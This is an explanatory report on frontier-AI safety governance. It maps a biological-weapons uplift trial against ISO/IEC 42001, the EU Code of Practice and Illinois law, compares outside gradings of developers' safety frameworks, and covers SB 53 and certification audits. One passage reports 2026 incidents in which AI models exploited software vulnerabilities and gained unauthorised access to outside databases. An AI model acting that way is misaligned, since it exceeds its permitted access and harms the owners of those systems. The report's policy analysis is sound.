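- Measure 7.2 requires a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must explain why the risk is acceptable, what would invalidate that conclusion and how the company decided to proceed.
- Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four jobs: overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, monitoring how staff manage them, and giving the board assurance that the process is adequate.

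The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Testers must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. The appendices give 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

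Section 10(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the signed text, requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Six of them concern the trial:

- (1) incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- (2) setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them;
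- (3) applying mitigations based on the results;
- (4) reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- (5) using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- (9) governing the process internally, so that staff carry it out.

The other four are updating the framework, securing unreleased weights, responding to incidents and managing the risks of internal use. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the Act takes effect, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

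### The finished mapping

The relation column compares what the practice does with what the requirement contains. "Subset" means that the practice covers only part of the requirement.

| Requirement | Relation | Reason | Missing piece | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 6.1.2, 8.2: assess AI risks | Subset | The trial assesses one risk from one model | Other risks; the likelihood of an attack | Trial report, risk criteria, risk register |
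| ISO 6.1.3, 8.3: treat the risks | Subset | Refusals and filters treat that one risk | Treatment of other risks | Treatment plan, safeguard logs |
| ISO 6.1.4, 8.4: assess the system's impact | Subset | The trial bears on one harm to the public | Effects on users and other groups | Trial report, impact assessment |
| ISO A.6.2.5: plan deployment and meet set requirements first | Equal | The plan sets conditions; the memo records that the company met them | None | Release plan, trial report, signed memo |
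| Code 3.2: evaluate the model | Subset | The trial measures help with biological weapons | Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests; outside evaluators | Trial report with sample outputs, evaluators' report |
| Code 4.1: set tiers and judge the risk | Subset | The threshold is a measurable tier | A higher tier; a safety margin; a justification | Framework, trial report, margin calculation |
| Code 4.2, 5.1: mitigate before proceeding | Subset | Staff added safeguards and tested them | Tests under attack; a new full risk assessment | Safeguard logs, attack results |
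| Code 7.2: report reasons for proceeding | Subset | The memo records a decision and its basis | Conditions that would undo it; delivery to the AI Office | Signed memo, model report |
| Code 8.1: assign responsibilities | Subset | The head of research manages the risk | Oversight, separate monitoring, assurance | Signed memo, role descriptions, board minutes |
| Act 10(a)(1): incorporate standards | No relationship | The procedure uses no outside standard | A published account of how the company uses standards | Framework, this table |
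| Act 10(a)(2): set and assess thresholds | Subset | The framework sets one threshold | Thresholds for other catastrophic risks | Framework, trial report |
| Act 10(a)(3): apply mitigations | Subset | Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards | Mitigations for other risks | Safeguard logs |
| Act 10(a)(4): review before deployment | Subset | The head of research reviews the results before release | Review before extensive internal use | Signed memo |
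| Act 10(a)(5): use third parties | No relationship | Employees ran the trial | An approach to outside assessment | Contract, evaluators' report |
| Act 10(a)(9): govern the process | Subset | A named executive signs | Checks that staff follow the rest of the framework | Signed memo, internal audit records |

The practice fully meets one of the 15 requirements, ISO's deployment control, because the company writes most of that control's content itself. It partly meets 12 others and does not address the remaining two. The company could truthfully report that it has mapped 87% of the requirements or that it has fully met 7%.

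Several gaps arise because the texts define the harm differently. The trial measures how much the model helps beginners, but the EU Code also covers models that would let skilled attackers do more damage. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A weapons risk counts only if the model provides "expert-level assistance", and information that people could find in similar form elsewhere is excluded. The group with only the internet shows roughly what people could achieve without the model. But a gain of 18 points doesn't show whether the model's help was expert-level, so the company would also need scores from experts.

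Another gap appeared only because the model did badly. The framework has one threshold, and the unprotected model crossed it. Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the model has not reached, so the company now has to add a higher tier. The Code allows the head of research to manage the risk, but in its example arrangement the executive who monitors the process cannot also run research or product development, so the head of research cannot sign for both roles.

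### How much risk is acceptable

If the company had set its threshold at 40 points, the gain of 18 would not have crossed it and the engineers would have added no filters. The head of research would still have signed, and the row for ISO's deployment control would still read "Equal".

The standard could hardly prevent this, because ISO/IEC wrote it for any organisation that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature". A limit suitable for a frontier laboratory would mean little to a shop with a chatbot. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Organisations can bring in other frameworks and their own experience.

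Mapping the standard to another general text does not supply the missing limit. In NIST's crosswalk between its AI framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, one item has organisations base their level of risk management on their own risk tolerance. NIST links it to clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, which also leave the criteria to the organisation. The link is correct, but neither provision sets a limit. A draft European standard on risk management for AI systems has the same gap. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* describes the draft as requiring "objective criteria for risk acceptability" without specifying acceptable levels.

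The EU Code requires the company to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and a limit of 40 points would be harder to defend than one of 15. But none of the Code's measures sets a maximum gain or a maximum probability of an attack. The figure of 50 people in the Illinois Act defines which harms are catastrophic but does not limit how likely they may be. A developer can start from METR's (2025) template framework, which is drawn mainly from the Code and includes example language and placeholder sections. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code, and the developer still has to choose the limits.

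One argument for leaving the number out is that nobody knows how a 15-point gain in a trial translates into a probability of mass casualties, and a legislature that guessed might fix a bad number in law for years. But leaving it out lets the company with the strongest commercial interest in a high threshold propose the threshold.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The second trial found a gain of 3 points, below the threshold of 15. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(20²/20 + 20²/20) = √40, or about 6.3 points. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors either side of the result, from about −10 to 16 points, so the trial has not ruled out a true gain above the threshold. With 200 people in each group, the standard error would be 2 points and the range −1 to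 7.

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 is meant for this kind of problem, since it must allow for uncertainty in the assessment. But the measure requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The company might set the margin at one or two standard errors, or it might only write a paragraph stating that it has considered the uncertainty.

The Code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines an appropriate measure as one that is "suitable and necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something newer. It defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as best. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If all of them ran trials with 20 people per group, trials that small could reasonably count as best practice.

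Other parts of the Code weaken that defence. The glossary places the state of the art above best practice, and Measure 3.2 requires at least the state of the art for evaluations. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. Under Measure 10.1 they must keep a record of why they chose a method, and the AI Office can request it. So the company sets the standard first, but an official can decide that it is too low. Under ISO's deployment control, by contrast, the company writes its own release criteria. What counts as "appropriate" under the Code therefore depends on how many capable staff the AI Office has and how often they request these records. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

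If the Code set a fixed rule, such as requiring 200 people per group, a company would run a trial of that size even when a smaller and better test existed. The drafters chose flexible wording partly because methods were changing quickly.

### One certificate, many models

If the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, neither the 18-point result nor the 3-point result would appear on it. The certificate lasts three years, during which the company may release a dozen models, and it would remain valid even if the trial for any one of them was poor.

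The certificate may not cover the whole company. Under clause 4.3, the organisation determines the scope of its AI management system, and ISO/IEC explains in a note that, within a larger entity, "organization" refers only to the part in scope. A group could certify the division that sells to businesses and leave out the laboratory that trains the models, so a customer should check the scope before relying on the certification logo.

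ISO/IEC claims only that an organisation that conforms can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability. That has some value, because a working management system makes it more likely that somebody will run the trial for the next model. A customer who wants to know about this model still needs the trial report, which shows what happened when the model was tested.

The EU Code organizes evidence by model. The company must write a report on each model, or one report for several closely linked models, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. "Model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards. The first trial, without filters, therefore remains part of the evidence after the second trial produces a better result.

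### When a company writes its own rules

In Illinois, the legal consequences depend on the company's own framework, in which it promised safeguards at a gain of 15 points or more. If it released the model with a gain of 18 and no safeguards, it would breach that commitment, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

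Now suppose the company raises the threshold to 25 before the trial. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Releasing the same model, with the same gain and no safeguards, would now comply with the framework. Section 10 does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

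Even so, the Act prevents some behaviour that a voluntary framework did not. The company can't quietly ignore its threshold, or change it materially without publishing a reason. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Act also protects staff who manage safety incidents from retaliation if they report violations. Journalists, customers and the Commission would at least be able to see a higher threshold.

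The wording of Section 10(a) also affects the two rows marked "No relationship". The company must describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards and using third parties, but the Act does not name a standard or specify how much of one the company must adopt. A sentence such as "We consider relevant international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001" might meet the wording of item (1) without changing anything the company does. A stronger answer would identify the clauses the company uses and link each to a procedure, as the table does. Even then, the standard would not supply a limit on risk, so the company would still rely on its own threshold. Illinois directs the company to describe its use of standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is intended to help an organisation meet the obligations that already apply to it.

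### How the table ages

Three months after release, the company connects the model to software that searches biological databases. Both trials tested the model without that software, so the 3-point gain no longer describes the product on sale. The memo is still signed, and the deployment row still reads "Equal".

Under the EU Code, the company may need to write a new report if access to new tools, further training or more computing power at the time of use materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

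Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. The framework must describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough, so the developer helps determine how long its existing evidence remains valid.

Under Measure 7.2, the report to the AI Office must list foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. A mapper can add the same list and the model version to each row that relies on the trial. With a note such as "Valid for version 1, without access to biological databases", the compliance team would have seen on the day the software went live that six rows needed attention.

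The texts will change too. The Code's chairs recommended regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### The differences that remain

Better wording, more rows and faster updates would repair some of these losses. Dhiman argues that others would remain, because AI governance texts differ in legal status, in what they govern and in their idea of risk. Dhiman's comparison covers ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, with most attention to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the same three differences appear in the example:

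| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code, safety chapter | Illinois Act, Section 10(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary standard with certification | Voluntary code that helps to show compliance with a law | Binding statute |
| What it governs | An organisation's management system | A model and its provider's handling of risk | A developer's published framework and whether the developer follows it |
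| Idea of risk | Criteria the organisation chooses | Probability and severity of systemic risks, four of them named | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |

The difference in legal status affects how far a row can serve as evidence of compliance. Dhiman calls it a "category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with a statute. Dhiman gives no example of a company that has done so, so the warning rests on the legal argument. That argument is sound for the EU, where the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues write that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", although the European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they showed compliance another way.

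Whether evidence in one column can be used in another depends on what each text governs. An organisation-wide rule that staff must test every model meets part of the ISO standard, but it does not show that they tested this particular model. Dhiman therefore expects many-to-many mappings, in which one activity produces both an organisational control and a record for a particular system.

Different definitions of risk can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that could help someone carry out a biological attack with at most 30 victims and little property damage would fall below the Illinois definition, but the EU Code lists biological attacks without a minimum number of victims. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the answer would depend on the company's criteria. In Dhiman's own comparison, a system can be high-risk under EU law because it appears on a list, even though a measurement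 under the NIST framework finds only a modest risk. Dhiman recommends recording each conclusion separately, because averaging them or keeping only the most favourable one would hide a legal duty.

The table is still useful because the same evidence can support several requirements, even when each needs its own conclusion. In the worked mapping, the trial report serves as evidence in six rows, the signed memo in five and the safeguard logs in three. Dhiman gives a similar example of software that decides which medical scans a radiologist should see first. One risk assessment of that software could supply the AI Act's risk-management file, the NIST measurements and an ISO impact assessment.

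How much work this saves is unknown. Dhiman leaves it to future research to compare companies that take this approach with those that run separate programmes, on duplicated controls and missed gaps. The approach plausibly saves work on documents such as the trial report, which a company writes once and checks against several texts. It saves less on the missing pieces, since hiring outside evaluators or appointing a separate monitoring executive costs the same however the table is arranged.

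### Deemed compliance

A legislature, unlike a mapper, can declare that meeting one text counts as meeting another, which lawyers call deemed compliance. The Illinois Act does this on a small scale in its rules on transparency reports. A developer that publishes the required information in a system card has complied with the relevant paragraph and need not write a separate document.

Section 17 goes much further. The Illinois General Assembly directed the state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, to designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow instead. A federal document qualifies only if it meets these conditions:

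- its rules for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to those of Illinois or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois;
- its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
- it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

The developer then declares to the agency that it intends to comply through that document. Until the developer withdraws the declaration, Illinois treats it as compliant with the Act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. Failing to meet them violates the Illinois Act, even when the federal document is only guidance. The penalty is uncertain because Section 25, which sets out the civil penalties for large developers, does not list this violation separately.

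The agency's decision is a mapping with legal force. The agency has to judge whether two texts are "substantially equivalent", and people can disagree about that phrase just as they can about "appropriate". None of the conditions explicitly mentions a published framework or capability thresholds. If Congress passed a law with strict audits and incident reports but no public framework, the agency would have to decide whether it managed catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Once the agency designated that law, a developer could rely on it without repeating the comparison row by row. The agency would have to update its guidance if the federal text stopped meeting the conditions.

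Deemed compliance is stronger than anything the EU Code offers. It is also broader than the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard, because that presumption covers only the points in the standard. But it applies only to the Act that grants it. Section 30 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so a declaration in Illinois would not help the company meet EU requirements.

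Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the EU Code can qualify under Section 17, because neither is a federal document. NIST's AI framework is federal guidance, but it fails the audit condition as it stands because it requires no independent audit. The company in the example can use an ISO certificate to support its answer to item (1) of Section 10(a), on incorporating standards, but it still has to meet the other nine items.

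## How AI developers' published safety frameworks compare with outside criteria

AI developers' published safety frameworks fall well short when outsiders grade them. The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It applies 65 criteria, based on practice in older industries rather than on a law, to the twelve frameworks then public, and gives a score and the reasoning for each of the 780 judgements.

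### How the scoring works

The criteria adapt risk management from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four dimensions:

- *Risk identification* covers finding known and unknown risks and working out how each could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds.
- *Risk treatment* covers security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
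- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. A framework scores lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will".

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own judgment of what matters, which produces some odd results. One criterion asks for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Multiplying the weights at each level gives this criterion 25% × 65% × 30% × 35% × 50%, or about 0.85% of the total. A "strong tone from the top" counts for 25% × 10% × 33%, or about 0.83%. A company could therefore gain almost as much from a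 well-written statement of its leaders' commitment as from a threshold that outsiders could test.

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
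| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that has adopted the best passage any of the twelve wrote on each criterion.

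### Strong and weak areas

Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Some companies are specific about subjects they already know well. Amazon scores 74% for protecting models from theft because it spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards. Anthropic gets full marks on testing frequency because it gives both a time interval and an increase in computing power that trigger a new evaluation.

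Nine of the twelve companies score zero on looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three score 10% or less. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. All twelve score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Seven don't mention an internal audit function for AI risk.

No company states the maximum risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI comes closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code also leave that number to the developer.

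Governance has the widest gap between the median and the peer ceiling, at 55 points, and risk analysis has the narrowest, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the causes differ. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company could adopt them now, but methods for turning a model's test results into a probability of disaster may not exist yet.

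The study also takes the 54% ceiling as evidence that stronger commitments are feasible, since some competitor has already made each one. But a policy writer could triple the median score by copying other companies' best paragraphs, without anyone in the lab changing what they do. Treating a better score as a sign of a safer model depends on the study's explicit assumption that better frameworks go along with lower risk.

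### What a score can't show

Anthropic's 34% is a benchmark score, not a compliance rate. The criteria resemble parts of the EU Code, but Stelling and colleagues leave matching them to the Code for future work. They call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The first of the three limits they name is that a framework may not describe what the company does, so a careful company that publishes little will score worse than a careless one with a well-written framework. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The second is that the method checks whether a process exists but not whether it is good. A developer can earn credit for a capability threshold set so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the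 necessary expertise.

The third limit is that the scores depend on judgement. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. That makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. If the reviewers had marked Anthropic one step lower on its coverage of known risks, its total would have fallen by 1.25 points, which is roughly its lead over OpenAI.

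Three of the study's six authors helped write the risk-management framework that the criteria come from. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the safety framework that came third. The study discloses the work for G42, and its reasoning is public, so readers who suspect favouritism can check G42's scores one at a time.

### The Future of Life Institute's tables

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared company documents more directly with regulation. Its table sets them beside the EU Code's provisions on safeguards and cybersecurity, with descriptions instead of scores. Anthropic states its stricter safeguards as outcomes to achieve, without measurable protocols. OpenAI gives illustrative examples of safeguards. Google DeepMind refers to general security levels and expects the actual measures to change. Meta lists possible mitigations but no fixed set, and xAI does not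 connect its mitigations to its thresholds. The institute found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Unlike SaferAI, the institute also used system cards, so its table includes a few actions that companies report taking. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattack capabilities. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google tested more often and brought forward its work on safeguards. Under the earlier definition of box-ticking, this case is informative because an unwelcome result changed what staff did, although the account comes from Google.

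In a later edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. On those four, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F. None of these three has published a framework. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulation they face.

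Mistral also received an F, although it had voiced support for the EU Code. Signatories to the Code submit their frameworks to the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has written an unpublished one.

For this edition, the Future of Life Institute extended its mapping beyond the EU Code to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers received the mapping as background and were free to set their own weights, so a company's grade doesn't depend on how many legal provisions it meets. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, which makes a B- much harder to trace than one of SaferAI's percentages.

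The index found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. SaferAI had found the same weaknesses, but the two assessments are not fully independent because SaferAI gave the institute its list of indicators and underlying evidence.

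The institute relies mainly on public information and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It can't verify the companies' claims, so it assumes that their official reports are truthful. Reading system cards as well as frameworks gives an assessor a better picture of what developers do in practice, but developers write both.

### How commitments changed between versions

Successive versions of a framework at least show whether a company's promises are getting firmer. Stelling and colleagues could compare two versions each from xAI and Google DeepMind, and both companies had weakened some of their wording during 2025:

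| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
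| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |

xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

A company may have good reasons for such changes. It may have learned that a threshold measured the wrong thing, or it may keep the details in an internal document. Neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes reflect new knowledge or weaker commitments. Anthropic did explain its change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from 2023, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute still wants Anthropic to reverse that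 change, and reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause.

### What developers did when the duties became law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote a second document to serve as their legal framework. Posting their voluntary frameworks instead would have made every sentence in them enforceable.

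Anthropic was the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, California's AI safety law, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as protecting model weights and responding to incidents. Anthropic says the new document is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

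Anthropic presents its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law. But the policy also says that it isn't designed to be comprehensive, and that separate documents will cover legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of the policy instead of Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework because they judged the policy more comprehensive. Anthropic's score of 34%, the highest in the study, is therefore for a document that the company has not designated as its SB 53 framework.

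OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It serves as the company's legal framework in California and, in the EU, as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, the document that the Code requires. The older Preparedness Framework stays in force as the foundation of OpenAI's approach and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes internal practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI's commitments are now spread across two partly overlapping public documents and a third that the public can read only in summary.

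Google DeepMind expanded its existing framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. It is unclear from these revisions whether either company also keeps a separate document for regulators.

### Two readings of the split

Separating the legal document from the voluntary policy makes clear which sentences are binding, so the Attorney General doesn't have to argue about whether a paragraph was a commitment or an aspiration. The split may also protect the voluntary policy. If one document served both purposes, a lawyer would go through it looking for promises the company might break, and a research team that wanted to try a stricter test would have to consider a $1 million penalty before writing it down. SB 53 also sets a specific penalty for breaking a published framework, so even a modest legal document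 gives the state something new to enforce.

The less generous reading is that a company puts a safe minimum in its legal framework and keeps its more ambitious promises where it can change them freely. OpenAI's word "baseline" fits this reading, as does the timing at Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. Two months later it removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. It chose to do so openly, since a promise that appears only in that policy isn't part of the framework the company offers for SB 53.

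The 2025 revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind somewhat support the first reading, since they show that a single document can also become vaguer. It is unknown whether legal advice caused those changes.

A row-by-row comparison would help decide between the readings. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements to a model. A reader could check whether the compliance framework contains the same numbers, then do the same for every other definite commitment in the older text. If most of them carried over at full strength, the split mainly made responsibility clearer. If the numbers were replaced with "regularly" or "as appropriate", the split lowered the standard that the state can enforce. Based on what the two companies have said so far, the second outcome seems more likely for commitments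 that go beyond the law, because both companies describe those as belonging in the voluntary document.

### How much detail to require

SB 53 requires a framework but leaves much of its content to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, identifies the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies say.

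Compliance can be verified only if a commitment is definite enough to check. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to imagine conduct that would violate this provision. Stelling and colleagues note that even with firmer wording, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

Fixed thresholds can go out of date, and there are other arguments against demanding too much detail. Some critics argue that rigid commitments distort a company's assessment of risk, presumably because an honest finding would force a drastic step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks can suit companies that are still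 learning how to manage these risks. But they find current frameworks better suited to that learning than to holding companies to account, which is the purpose SB 53 gives them.

California could require companies to give details about their process without setting the limits itself. Each framework would have to state a threshold, the test used to measure it, who decides, and the reason for choosing that threshold. Companies could still change the threshold, but a vague statement would no longer meet the requirement.

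### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has so far done little to verify that companies follow their safety frameworks. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that it offers no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group and was arguing against using the law as a national model, but supporters of the law now describe a similar gap. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors call it a critical first step and say that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their support deserves some caution because one of them now works at Anthropic and a member of the advisory group now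 works at OpenAI.

Incident reporting failed an early test in 2026, when AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake. The law would not have covered the incident even if a developer had written a precise framework and followed every line of it.

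California has since begun to add the missing checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws: one creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on these laws. He also ordered them to recommend by 16 November whether independent verification should become mandatory, whether auditors should work inside the companies, and how to widen incident reporting.

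## What auditors accept as evidence

If California makes outside verification mandatory, somebody will have to decide what counts as proof that a developer follows its framework. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still has no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 follows detailed rules from two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI. Many clauses of both appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation board uses to examine certification bodies.

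### From scope statement to certificate

Suppose the company in the worked example, which tested whether its model helps with biological weapons, applies for a certificate. It first proposes a scope, which can be as narrow as a single department, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. But the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the company proposes only the division that sells to businesses, that division's risk assessment must still cover what it receives from the laboratory that trains the models.

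The certification body then works out how long the audit should take. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, starts from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. Headcount is a convenient way to estimate how much there is to inspect, but it doesn't measure danger well. Thirty people could build a more dangerous model than a bank with a thousand staff working on chatbots, so the adjustments matter a lot.

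Before the audit, the company must declare any relevant information it will not show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well a control works. A frontier developer might well want to withhold the transcripts of its weapons tests. The certification body decides whether it can audit adequately without the withheld information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

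In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and other documents to judge how the system is designed and whether the company is ready for a full audit. Sigman (2025), a manager at the audit firm Schellman, says in *ISO 42001* that this typically takes one or two days. The auditors point out anything that could become a nonconformity, and the company can fix it before they return.

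Stage 2 typically lasts one to three weeks. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records to find out whether the system operates as designed. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they have to confirm that the company follows its own policies and procedures, so they might check that the head of research signed a memo for each release they examine. They must also check that the company has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment. If the company listed biological weapons as a serious risk but had no control for them, the auditors could object. But the standard contains no figure they could use to judge a threshold of 15 points.

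The certification body agrees the audit dates with the company in advance. A guide, usually from the company, accompanies each auditor. Certification bodies can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classifies a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One unsigned memo among twelve, for a trial that certainly took place, would probably be minor. A release that went out without a trial, and without anyone in the company noticing the omission, would probably be major because it casts doubt on the whole release process. The auditors must tie each finding to a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because they could later have to audit their own advice.

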